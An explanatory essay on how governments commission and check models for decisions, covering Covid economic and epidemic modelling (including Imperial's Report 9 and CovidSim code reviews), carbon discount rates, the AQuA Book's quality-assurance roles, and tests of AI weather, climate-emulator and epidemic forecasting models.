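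The Treasury said it did not rely on the joint model because the results changed greatly with the assumptions about behaviour and immunity, and there were no past data from which to estimate them. It also said the model was too coarse to show which restrictions to impose, where to impose them, or what to do about schools. Clare Lombardelli said in a June 2022 speech, *Covid and the UK Economy*, that officials could have built "economic models all day long, and they would have been wrong". The Treasury argued against an economic SAGE because the Office for Budget Responsibility and the Bank of England already did similar work, and because publishing gloomy projections could alarm markets and help make the projections come true.

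The Economics Observatory replies that officials who set a model aside still reason about how the virus and the economy affect each other, and that this reasoning is also a model, but one nobody else can inspect. It adds that the Bank's ordinary models are sensitive to assumptions too, and that SPI-M-O handled the same problem by running a range of scenarios.

The critics have the better argument on sensitivity, because the September briefing made a firm recommendation based on less analysis than went into the model that the Treasury thought too uncertain. The Treasury is more convincing about detail, since a minister cannot use a model of the whole economy to decide whether to close pubs or schools. Its worry about markets is a reason to take care over publication, but does not explain why SAGE's scientists knew so little.

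Even crude joint models probably could not have prevented the late lockdowns or Eat Out to Help Out, the Treasury's subsidy for restaurant meals in August 2020, although the critics also claim that they could have. The Treasury had a joint model that same month, and its early results favoured advice over orders. Ministers lacked an open comparison that both epidemiologists and economists had checked. In an email quoted in Civil Service World's *Science adviser sounded alarm over Treasury modelling, Covid Inquiry told*, a government scientist wrote that the Treasury's infectious disease modelling had "no endorsement from me". Outside economists presented their research to the Treasury but could do little to help because it did not share its own, according to *The Treasury during Covid* (2023), a report by the Institute for Government, a think tank.

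One witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the Joint Intelligence Committee combines different kinds of evidence into one assessment for foreign policy, but that domestic policy had no equivalent. The UK Government (2026) responded to Hallett in March with plans for a Cabinet Office taskforce, under a "Senior Responsible Owner", to coordinate data and analysis for decisions across government in any long emergency. It also promised to study the indirect harms of restrictions while preparing options for a future pandemic. This would make somebody responsible for combining the estimates, but ministers would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm.

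### How a discount rate decides the answer

Climate policy requires that kind of comparison across generations, and analysts usually make it with a single number. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At a rate *r*, a harm of *H* dollars in *t* years counts today as

*H* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

A harm of $1,000 in 100 years is therefore worth about $138 today at a 2% discount rate, about $52 at 3% and just over $1 at 7%.

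Economists often calculate the discount rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, *r* = *ρ* + *ηg*. Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and *ρ* is the yearly discount applied to a harm only because it comes later. If *g* is 2%, *η* is 1 and *ρ* is zero, the rate is 2%. Raising *ρ* to 1% makes the rate 3% and cuts the $138 present value to $52. Economists can forecast growth, but choosing *ρ* requires a judgement about how much people not yet born should count.

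In its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the net harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. The calculation has four steps. Analysts first project population, income and emissions to 2300. A climate model then estimates the extra warming from an extra ton. Damage models convert that warming into dollar losses from effects such as lower harvests and earlier deaths. Finally, the analysts discount the losses back to the year of the emission.

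| Discount rate | $1,000 of harm in 100 years, valued today | One ton emitted in 2020 | One ton emitted in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $85 | $120 | $140 |
| 2.0% | $138 | $190 | $230 |
| 1.5% | $226 | $340 | $380 |

The carbon costs are in 2020 dollars. EPA's rates are starting values that vary over time, whereas the $1,000 example holds each rate constant.

Suppose a rule would prevent 10 million tons of emissions in 2030 and cost industry $2 billion. The benefit is $1.4 billion at a discount rate of 2.5%, so the rule fails a cost-benefit test, but at 2% the benefit is $2.3 billion and the rule passes. Going from EPA's highest discount rate to its lowest nearly triples the cost of a ton emitted in 2020, while switching between its three damage models changes that cost by less than a fifth.

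EPA based its three rates on market interest rates, which show how people trade present money against future money. A good argument for this is that later generations might prefer the proceeds of investing the $2 billion to a slightly cooler climate. But the argument holds only if somebody makes the investment and passes it on. The people who will live with the warming in 2150 also take no part in today's markets. An analyst cannot use more data to settle whether market rates are the right basis, so a minister should choose the rate, or at least see whether the decision changes with it.

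Telegraph India's *Carbon ostrich of climate change economics* puts the US government's social cost of carbon at $42 a ton under Barack Obama, less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden. The first Trump administration lowered the figure without any new climate science. EPA's report explains that the administration kept the same models but tried to count only harm within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. The later rise reflected new methods as well as lower discount rates.

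The second Trump administration has abandoned the official figure. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Jeffrey Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote that agencies should consider emissions only where a statute plainly requires it. He wrote that they should not put a price on the harm, because the uncertainties are too great, and he expected few or no exceptions. Where the law requires an estimate, agencies are to follow guidance from 2003, the source of the 3% and 7% discount rates, and generally count only domestic effects.

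Clark's argument resembles the Treasury's. He is right that a firm-looking dollar figure can mislead when set beside a compliance cost that is much better known, but giving a range would fix that. Leaving out the figure makes the benefit zero in any cost-benefit comparison, and a federal appeals court had already objected to that in 2008, when it held that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero". Clark also lists the discount rate among the uncertainties, although it is largely a choice the government must make and defend.

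The administration has since removed many of the rules for which agencies would need an estimate. In February 2026 it reversed EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, according to Fair Observer's *Undoing the Endangerment Finding*. In September EPA repealed carbon limits on power plants and proposed to end the remaining ones, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026). In October, Zycher's *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (2026) reported that the administration was rescinding limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. EPA had published its 2023 carbon costs to support those methane limits.

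A discount rate that appears only in a technical appendix can be harder to challenge than an open refusal to count future damage, because few people will find it. EPA followed good practice by putting its three rates side by side in the summary. It also warns there that the estimates omit most damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, which in effect values that damage at zero.

### A commission a minister could sign

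Ministers have reasons to avoid writing such choices down. If a minister records how much risk of hospitals overflowing is acceptable, opponents can quote it, and it is easier to claim success when the objective is vague. Those are also reasons for parliament to insist on a written commission. Lack of time is a better reason not to write one, but a commission can fit on a page, and a minister can issue a new version when the facts change.

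The example below is for an imaginary epidemic of a respiratory virus in England. The dates and figures are illustrative.

- Decision. The health secretary will decide by 12 October whether to impose new restrictions from 19 October.
- Objective. Keep urgent hospital care available to everyone who needs it, with the least total harm from the virus and the restrictions.
- Options. Compare (a) the present rules, (b) stronger advice without new rules, (c) closing pubs and restaurants for two weeks, (d) closing schools as well, and (e) a four-week lockdown. The minister does not currently intend to choose (e), but model it fully. Show the effect of starting each new measure two weeks later. The modellers may add one option of their own.
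- Harms. Estimate deaths and serious illness from the virus, deaths from delayed treatment of other conditions, lost jobs and output, and lost schooling. Measure each against option (a) and not against life before the epidemic. Show who bears it, by age and income. List any harm that you cannot estimate, and do not enter it as zero.
- Time horizon. Report hospital demand to 31 March, and jobs and schooling for two years. Apply no discount rate over this period.
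- Acceptable risk. The minister will accept at most a 1 in 20 chance that patients with the virus need more than 20,000 beds on any day before 31 March. Give that chance for every option.
- Weighing the harms. Do not add deaths, jobs and schooling into one score. The minister will weigh them and give reasons.
- Assumptions. Name the five that most affect the ranking of the options, say who supplied each, and show how far each would have to change to alter the ranking.
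- Working method. SPI-M-O and the Treasury will use the same infection estimates, and each will review the other's work. If the evidence cannot support an answer in this much detail, say so within 24 hours and propose a simpler question.
- Changes and publication. Only the minister may change the objective, the harms or the acceptable risk. The department will publish this commission with the results, and will give reasons for anything it withholds.
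- Signed by the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care, with name, date and version number.

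## Checking a climate or epidemic model before it is used

Once a signed commission has specified what a model should estimate, analysts still need to find out whether the estimate is credible. They can do this with five checks, and should start with the code because a mistake there can invalidate every later check.

1. Is the code right? The program should correctly solve the equations its builders wrote down.
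2. Do the inputs fit the case? A value measured in another country, or for another disease, may be wrong here.
3. Which assumptions drive the result? A few usually matter far more than the rest.
4. Does the model match observations, preferably ones its builders did not use to adjust it?
5. Is it fit for this question? A good model of hospital demand may be a poor guide to closing schools.

Government analysts use "verification" to mean checking the code and "validation" to mean checking whether the analysis suits its purpose. Validation includes most of the other checks.

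### What Report 9 estimated

The best-known British epidemic model of 2020 has since gone through all five. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March, a week before the first lockdown, gave Imperial College London's estimates of how different measures would affect deaths and hospital demand. Imperial's program, CovidSim, simulates a population person by person. It uses census data to assign people to households, schools and workplaces, and infected people may then infect others there or in the community. Imperial had built an earlier version for pandemic influenza.

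The team compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic, with suppression, which pushes R below 1 so that infections fall. These are the estimates for Great Britain if each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others:

| Policy | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures, and no change in people's behaviour | 510,000 |
| Best mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, and keep over-70s apart from others for four months | about 250,000 |
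| Fullest suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everybody, closed schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years |

The suppression figures vary because the model switches distancing and closures on when weekly intensive-care cases pass a threshold, and off when they fall. The lowest threshold gave the fewest deaths. Distancing was in force for 71% to 78% of the two years.

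Ferguson and colleagues called the scenario with no measures unlikely, because frightened people would change their behaviour anyway. The figure of 510,000 deaths applied to that scenario, so the much lower death toll in the first wave does not show that it was wrong.

### What the code reviews established

Imperial released a cleaned-up version of the code, not the original, in April 2020. In *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts*, Boland and Zolfagharifard (2020) quoted the co-founder of a software company who compared the code to "a bowl of angel hair pasta". Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, reviewed programmers' complaints in Communications of the ACM. The program had about 15,000 lines and few comments, and critics said it buried assumptions in the code.

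The most serious complaint about CovidSim was that it could give different answers from the same starting point. The program uses random numbers to decide who infects whom. A "seed" fixes the sequence, so two runs with the same seed should match exactly. A mismatch makes errors harder to trace but need not bias an average over many runs. Graeme Ackland, a physicist who tested the code, calls the seeding bug "irrelevant" in the University of Edinburgh's *COVID‑19 Modelling & Epidemiological Analysis*.

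Stephen Eglen of Cambridge ran the released code independently. His output files matched those Ferguson supplied, and most differences from the published report were under 5%, according to the University of Cambridge. His test showed that the code roughly reproduces the published numbers, but code with a wrong equation could do the same, and Eglen did not review the epidemiology. Another team later reproduced the original version's results exactly, but only in one cloud computing environment, and failed to do so on a Linux machine.

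Agreement between separately written programs is better evidence, because two teams are unlikely to make the same coding mistake. The *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) to the Covid-19 inquiry explains that formal proof of correctness is rarely feasible except for the simplest epidemic models. Modellers instead compare programs given the same inputs, or test simple cases with known answers. Ferguson reports that a much simpler Imperial model later gave almost identical results for the UK, and that a model from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine gave very similar ones.

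A minister's adviser could even have checked the largest number with a calculator. In the simplest epidemic model, the share of people *z* who are eventually infected satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*R*₀*z*),

where *R*₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. With *R*₀ at 2.4, *z* is about 88%. If 0.9% of infections are fatal, as Imperial assumed, a population of 65 million would suffer about 515,000 deaths. The match is partly luck, since CovidSim infected only 81% of people, but it shows that a hidden bug was not needed to produce half a million deaths. Two inputs were enough.

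### Which inputs mattered

Those inputs came from early and patchy data. Ferguson and colleagues took their starting value of 2.4 from the growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and adjusted Chinese estimates of the death rate to Britain's older population. They estimated that between 0.4% and 1.4% of infections would be fatal. For spread in schools, they relied on experience with influenza and assumed that children caught the virus as easily as adults. Ferguson now accepts that this assumption was wrong for children under 14 in the first wave, and that the model probably overstated the effect of closing schools.

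Revising one input changed the conclusion. New figures from Italy and the UK roughly doubled the demand for intensive care assumed in earlier planning, and the health service became clearer about how many beds it could add. With this information, the team concluded only a few days before publication that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals. A reviewer who had spent that week tidying the code would have missed this important correction to the input.

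Sensitivity analysis finds the inputs that most affect a model's results by systematically changing inputs and measuring how much the results change. Wouter Edeling of CWI, a Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, and colleagues did this for CovidSim, which has 940 inputs. According to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, the team chose 60 to test after discussions with Imperial, and varied them by up to 20%. It kept 19 for the final analysis, which ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

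Three of the 19 parameters accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The last two describe human behaviour, which a laboratory can't measure.

The model also magnified uncertainty. In the stricter scenario, the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was about 0.20 for the inputs, on average, and 0.61 for deaths, roughly three times as much. In the other scenario, the spread for deaths was twice that for the inputs. Where the Imperial report had given a single figure of 8,700 deaths, the average across the new runs was nearly twice that, and a few runs came out five or six times as high. A minister who saw only the single figure would have thought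 the policy much safer than the new runs showed.

Edeling's team held *R*₀ and the thresholds for distancing fixed, so its ranges understate the full uncertainty. In Report 9, projected deaths depended heavily on the threshold, which the government could choose. With all four measures and *R*₀ at 2.4, waiting for 400 intensive-care cases a week instead of 60 raised projected deaths from 8,700 to 39,000. Raising *R*₀ from 2.0 to 2.6, with the threshold at 60, only roughly doubled them, from 5,600 to 12,000.

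### Comparing the model with what happened

With the inputs from March 2020, CovidSim's simulated epidemic started too slowly, and the ranges from Edeling's team did not capture the UK's recorded deaths well. Rice, Wynne and colleagues found in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020) that the model could track the deaths accurately with an *R*₀ of about 3.0 to 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. Report 9 used no *R*₀ value above 2.6. A higher value also fits later estimates of how quickly infections had doubled.

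A good fit found afterwards is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that changing other settings might also have fitted the deaths. Report 9 also did not model the lockdown that the government imposed. Its fullest package of measures was closer to those announced in the week before the lockdown, so part of any mismatch comes from comparing two different policies.

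No country provides a clean test of the half-million estimate. Critics claimed that the model predicted far more deaths in Sweden, which had only light restrictions, than occurred there. Ferguson points to Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by autumn 2020. Excess deaths there reached about 0.25% of the population in two months, and a further 0.2% in a three-month wave the next spring. In a population the size of Great Britain's, the same share over both waves would be about 290,000 people. The countries differ in age and hospital care, but Bulgaria's deaths make it hard to dismiss a predicted six-figure toll as a product of bad programming.

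### What Report 9 could and could not decide

The report was well suited to answering one question, whether hospitals could cope under mitigation. It estimated that even the best mitigation policy would leave peak demand for intensive care at least eight times higher than hospitals could supply. If that estimate had been four times too high, there would still have been at least two patients for every bed. None of the later findings about the code or the inputs comes close to reversing the conclusion that hospitals would be overwhelmed, and a higher *R*₀ strengthens it.

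In the original simulation, adding school and university closures to the best mitigation policy reduced deaths by about 30% instead of 50%. Rice and colleagues reproduced this odd result and explained it. The simulated closures protect young people for three months, but the virus then returns to a population with little immunity and reaches old people once their own protection ends. This result was a poor guide to closing schools because neither the original simulation nor theirs includes a vaccine. The UK began vaccinating in December 2020, and after that, delaying an infection could prevent it altogether.

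The report also left out economic and ethical consequences, as Ferguson and colleagues stated, but they still concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Ferguson accepts that this proposed a policy, though he felt that the government had in effect already chosen it. The model supported the narrower claim that any policy leaving R above 1 would overwhelm hospitals. Whether suppression was the right policy also depended on the consequences that the report left out.

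Every outside review described here came after the government had acted. In an emergency, a department cannot wait months for a sensitivity study, but within a day or two it can do a rough calculation by hand, rerun the model with its main inputs set to their extremes, and ask another group for an independent estimate. According to Ferguson, SPI-M-O always asked at least two groups for comparable work. Publishing the code earlier would also have helped. CWI notes that its study was possible only because Imperial had released CovidSim, and that some other models used in government briefings remained closed.

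### Climate models that run hot

Climate modellers have decades of observations to test against and more time for testing, but a user can still err by trusting every model equally. Climate sensitivity, a standard measure of a model's response, is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In the generation of models that the IPCC used for its sixth assessment, published in 2021, sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C. In the previous generation it reached at most 4.7°C. Several of the new models projected more warming than other evidence supports, which climate scientists call the "hot model" problem.

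Much of the extra warming in these models came from clouds, and in some models it followed an improvement in how clouds were represented. Older models tended to put too much ice in cold clouds. As the simulated planet warmed, the ice turned to liquid droplets, which reflect more sunlight, and this limited the warming. When modellers corrected the clouds to contain more liquid from the start, they weakened this effect. Improving one part of a model can therefore make its overall answer worse, if the old mistake had been cancelling out another.

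Testing climate models against past temperatures has identified some that project too much warming. CESM2, an American model, simulated the last ice age as more than 11°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, whereas the IPCC puts the difference at 5 to 7°C. Others simulated faster warming over recent decades than was observed.

Earlier IPCC reports had leaned heavily on the spread of the models themselves. For the sixth assessment, scientists estimated sensitivity from several kinds of evidence:

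- the physics of clouds, water vapour and other processes that strengthen or weaken warming;
- the warming measured since the nineteenth century;
- ancient climates, both colder and warmer than today's;
- links across models between something observable now and future warming.

The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. To project temperatures, the IPCC gave more weight to models that reproduced recent warming and combined the results with those of a simple model tuned to this sensitivity estimate. Its estimate of 2.7°C for a middle emissions path came from this process, not from a plain average of the models.

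Anyone can download climate models' output, and many users simply average it. Suppose six models have climate sensitivities of 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 5.2 and 5.5°C. Their average is 3.7°C, but without the two highest it is 2.9°C. On high emissions paths, averaging all the real models overstates warming late this century by several tenths of a degree compared with the IPCC's assessment. This can distort policy as well as research. If an analyst overestimates the warming from each ton of carbon dioxide by 20%, the carbon budget for a given temperature limit is about a sixth too small.

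Discarding the hot models would be a mistake too. Recent warming is an imperfect test of them, because shifting patterns of ocean temperature may have temporarily reduced it, and the IPCC did not rule out a sensitivity above 5°C. The climate scientist James Hansen argues for about 4.5°C. A minister who wants to know how bad things could get should see a hot model's results, labelled as an unlikely case. Hot models reach a given level of warming, such as 2°C, too early, but their projections of local heat or rainfall at that level may still be useful. For these questions, users can compare models at the same amount of global warming and estimate separately when the world will reach it.

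### The Aqua Book

The UK government's rules for checking models grew out of a mistake in a competition to run a railway line. In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose a new operator for the West Coast main line between London and Glasgow, but in October it cancelled the competition because its own calculations were wrong. To work out how much financial backing each bidder should provide in case the business failed, officials had used a tool that colleagues had built for another purpose. They mistook its figures, which excluded inflation, for ones that included it, so the required sums were too low.

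The government ordered a review of its models, led by Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's top official. HM Treasury then published *The Aqua Book* (2015), its guidance on analytical quality assurance. In *Guidance on producing quality analysis for government*, Beeley quotes the book's reference to "difficulties" with the rail competition and lists three roles from the 2015 edition: commissioning the analysis, carrying it out and assuring it.

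The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), has four roles. A team may fill a role, but one individual must be accountable for it. The last column of the table applies the roles to the imaginary epidemic commission above.

| Role | Main duties | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Sets the question, accepts the work as fit for purpose, and applies its limits | Health secretary |
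| Analyst | Designs and runs the analysis, tests it, and describes its limits | Lead modeller |
| Assurer | Reviews the analyst's tests, adds others, and reports errors | Modeller from another university |
| Approver | Examines the work of both and confirms that the checks were adequate | The department's chief analyst |

In a small project, one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. The amount of checking should match the harm a mistake could do. If there is too little time for this checking, the analysts should say so in a written statement that lists the known limits. They can also follow separate guidance for urgent work. Report 9, written between 12 and 16 March, would have needed such a statement.

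The new edition treats most AI as a "black box", a model whose inner workings people cannot see or easily understand. Since an assurer can't follow the model's reasoning line by line, the edition places more weight on the design and on having subject experts test the outputs. Before building anything, the commissioner and analyst should discuss whether AI suits the problem. The analyst should consider testing the model on data kept out of its training, setting automatic alarms for odd behaviour, and deciding in advance when to retrain it. A model trained on past data can get worse as the world changes, so somebody has to keep checking it after approval. The approver must sign off that the team has dealt with the risks and ethical questions.

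The advice on AI is sensible, but much of it lists things to "consider", and a hurried team could consider them all and do none. The firmest rules are the general ones, that somebody must check all analysis and that the checker must be independent of the analyst. An approver who wants more certainty about an AI model should ask for the test results, not just confirmation that tests took place.

### Owning the model and answering for the decision

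A department can fill all four roles with capable people and still leave the decision-maker without an understanding of the analysis's limits. An official often commissions the analysis on a minister's behalf. The official then has the duty to understand those limits, and the minister may receive only the result.

The person who approves a model and the minister who acts on it are accountable for different things, even when the minister commissioned the model. The approver, whom some departments call the senior responsible officer, answers for whether the model was good enough and whether the right people checked it. If the minister uses the model to close schools, the minister answers for that decision and the harm it does. Suppose the model assumes that children spread a virus as easily as adults. The analyst should explain why that assumption was reasonable and make it easy to find. The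 approver should explain why it passed the checks. The minister should explain why the case for closing schools was strong enough even though the assumption might be wrong, and cannot simply reply that the model had passed its checks.

A minister who ignores a model's clearly stated limits cannot fairly blame the modellers. But in the rail case, an operator or minister who had not worked on the calculation could not have spotted the inflation error from the final figure.

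Outsiders may find it hard to tell who holds each role. The Government Analysis Function asks departments to publish a list of their most important models at least once a year, with each model's name and use, but it does not ask for the names of the people accountable. Departments can also leave models off the list, for instance while a policy is still being developed, which is when a parliament might most want to ask about them. A department could add to each entry the names of the person who approved the model and the person who decided to rely on it.

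## Checking AI forecasts and AI-written briefings

Analysts reviewing an epidemic or climate model can first check whether the program correctly solves the equations its builders wrote. They cannot do this with a model learned from data, because nobody wrote its rules. They have to judge it mostly by its results, so the choice of test matters a great deal.

### Weather forecasts

Weather agencies have the most experience of checking AI forecasts, because they can score a forecast within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from a machine-learning system called AIFS in 2025, and it still runs its physics model alongside. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5% to 15% smaller than the physics model's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. AIFS is also substantially better at predicting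 the paths of tropical cyclones, but it tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is coarser, at 31 km compared with the physics model's 9 km. ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026.

The US weather agency, NOAA, made its AI model by further training GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system, on data from NOAA and ECMWF (NOAA, 2025). A 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that the older model needs, according to TechSpot, although the 0.3% excludes the computing used for training. NOAA also runs an AI ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain they are. Its forecasts stay useful 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics ensemble's, according to Ocean News' *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that a hybrid that pools 31 forecasts from each ensemble consistently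 beats both.

The hybrid's success is a good reason to keep the physics model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) gives another. AI weather models train on reanalyses (reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics model) and usually take their starting conditions from a physics model. If an agency let its physics model decline, its AI forecasts would get worse too.

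For the same reason, a change to the physics model can affect an AI model that has not itself changed. Before its 2026 upgrade, ECMWF ran four outside companies' AI models on two months of starting conditions from the new version and compared their scores with those from the old one, according to ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models*. A department that buys an AI model should repeat its tests when the model's inputs change.

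### Record heat and the choice of test

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether AI can forecast weather more extreme than any in its training data. Early studies found that physics models did better on record-breaking events. *Beyond the record* (2026) attributes this largely to the kind of forecast tested, since the AI models each gave a single answer and were trained to keep the average error small.

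That kind of training favours caution. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit town A or town B. A forecast of 40 for A and nothing for B is exactly right half the time and badly wrong in both towns the other half, so its average squared error, added over the two towns, is 1,600. Forecasting 20 for both towns lowers that error to 800, even though it describes a storm that cannot happen.

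Choosing cases after the outcomes are known makes such a model look even worse. If a forecaster correctly gives a one in ten chance of 42°C, the central forecast will be below 42°C. A study of only the days that reached 42°C will therefore find the central forecast too low every time, whether or not the model can handle unprecedented heat.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, instead tested AI models that give probabilities for a range of outcomes. These models forecast record heat over land better than ECMWF's physics ensemble in every region and at every lead time tested, and they missed fewer records. This is strong evidence that AI can forecast extremes beyond the historical record, at least for heat some days ahead. It does not show how a model would perform in a climate several degrees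 warmer.

### How an emulator learns the climate

A climate emulator is a machine-learning model that imitates a slower climate model or the observed climate. One of the best known is ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Its developers train it roughly as follows:

1. They choose the examples, either a reanalysis of real weather or the output of a physics model.
2. They divide these into snapshots six hours apart, each giving temperature, humidity and wind across the globe.
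3. The program receives a snapshot, together with outside conditions such as sea temperature and carbon dioxide, and predicts the next snapshot.
4. The training software measures the error and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce it, again and again.
5. To simulate a climate, the developers feed each prediction back in as the next starting point. A year takes 1,460 steps.

The AI climate model ACE2 runs about 130 times as fast as the physics model it imitates, according to Beucler and colleagues. But it is trained to be accurate over a few hours or days, while climate is a set of averages over decades. A version that predicts tomorrow's weather slightly better can simulate the long-term climate less accurately. ACE2's developers therefore also run each candidate version for several simulated years and use the results to choose between versions.

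A harder problem is that past data does not show which cause had which effect. Carbon dioxide and sea temperatures have risen together, so a program can match past data while overstating the effect of either one. The two rules in this table, which use invented numbers, fit past data equally well.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over land per degree of ocean warming | 1.2°C | 0.2°C |
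| Warming over land per unit of carbon dioxide | 0.1°C | 0.6°C |
| Past: ocean 1°C warmer, carbon dioxide up 2 units | 1.4°C | 1.4°C |
| Test: ocean 4°C warmer, carbon dioxide unchanged | 4.8°C | 0.8°C |

More data of the same kind would not separate them. Only cases in which the two causes move independently can do that.

An early version of ACE2 behaved much like rule B. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) gave it the observed sea temperatures from 1980 to 2020 but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. The simulated air warmed by only about 0.3°C, although the warming ocean alone should have produced most of the observed rise. With oceans 4°C warmer, the same version predicted that land would cool.

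Clark and colleagues fixed this by changing the training examples. They ran the physics model nine times, for five simulated years each, warming the sea steadily while resetting carbon dioxide to a random level every 30 days. An emulator trained partly on these runs reproduced the physics model's response to oceans 4°C warmer with a typical error of 0.22°C, and it needed about a quarter fewer examples than its predecessors.

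The new emulator leaves out other drivers of climate, such as changes in air pollution, and inherits the physics model's biases. Even an accurate emulator of a climate model that overestimates warming would overestimate it too. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the new emulator ran normally for five centuries, then the simulated planet warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years for no physical reason.

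### Tests outside the training data

Developers usually test a model on data they kept out of its training, but the value of the test depends on which data they keep out. The version of ACE2 that learned from real weather was trained on 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022 and validated on 1996–2000, according to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025). Since the training data included years both cooler and warmer than the validation period, the model's success in that period is little evidence of how well it would perform in a climate warmer than any on record.

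*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test for eight AI climate models from six groups. Nearly all the models were trained only on data up to 2014, and all had to simulate the warmer decade of 2015–2024 given that decade's sea temperatures. The organisers also asked for simulations with every ocean 2°C and 4°C warmer. They did not allow carbon dioxide as an input, because it rises so steadily that a model can use it to identify the date and learn when particular events happened.

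Most of the AI models had smaller average errors on the historical climate than the physics model included for comparison, which had not been fitted to the same data. Several underestimated the warming of the last decade. The AI models disagreed widely when run with warmer oceans, and three of the eight wrongly predicted cooling over land. Anyone who ranked the models only by how well they matched the past could have chosen one of those three.

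NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, came close to the physics model in the warm-ocean test. It solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses machine learning for processes too small for its grid, such as those in clouds. Its result fits the idea that known physics helps a model cope with new conditions. But DLESyM, which learns the whole atmosphere from data, did about as well, so a model can pass such a test without a hybrid design, and hybrid models still need to be tested.

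In *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026), researchers trained 336 hybrid emulators and ran 1,008 tests on conditions unlike those in training, such as a different season. Errors grew as conditions moved further from the training data, across regions and emulator designs. A department can ask for this kind of test without paying for new simulations.

Beucler and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for AI in climate modelling. Users must be able to change each outside influence, such as greenhouse gases or land use, separately, and developers must test the model on conditions outside its training data. A minister's adviser could sensibly insist on both, since a carbon budget depends on the effect of changing one influence. But they are only minimums, because nobody can observe the climate of 2080, and a perfect score against a physics model shows only that an AI emulator copies that model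 well.

### Epidemic forecasts and new variants

Epidemic forecasters have far fewer examples to work from than weather forecasters. A reanalysis contains thousands of days of global weather, whereas each country had a handful of COVID-19 waves, each with different rules, variants and levels of immunity. In a 2025 review in Nature, *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics*, Kraemer and colleagues are hopeful that AI can get more out of routine surveillance data, but also discuss its limits, including problems of explanation and accountability.

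PandemicLLM, which Du and colleagues described in Nature Computational Science in 2025, adapts a language model to forecast the trend in COVID-19 hospital admissions over the next few weeks. Besides case counts, it uses written descriptions of public health rules and reports on which variants are spreading. Most forecasting models cannot use such text. In tests on all 50 US states over 19 months, it did better than existing models.

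Google researchers had AI write the forecasting software itself. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün and colleagues describe a language model that writes a program, scores it on past data, and then repeatedly revises the most promising versions. Fourteen of the resulting programs forecast US COVID-19 hospital admissions more accurately than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forecast, which combines the work of many expert teams. This result is impressive, but a search through many programs will keep some that did well by luck, so a fair test must use weeks that played no part in the search.

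Even a fair test on past waves can mislead when a new variant arrives. Suppose a program has learned that 4% of confirmed cases end up in hospital, and a milder variant cuts that to 1.5%. For 100,000 cases, it will predict 4,000 admissions instead of 1,500. A mechanistic model using the old figure would be wrong by the same amount, but an analyst could see the 4%, ask whether it still holds, and rerun the model with a range of values. In a learned model, the figure may not exist as a separate number that an analyst can check. PandemicLLM's use of reports on variants should help, provided the new variant resembles earlier ones.

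Machine-learned forecasts are also a poor basis for choosing restrictions. Governments tend to close schools when infections are rising, so a program trained on past data may associate closures with rising admissions, much as ACE2 attributed warming from the sea to carbon dioxide. That association can help the program forecast next week's admissions quite well. But if a minister used it to predict the effect of closing schools, it could wrongly show that closures increase admissions.

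### AI-written summaries and briefings

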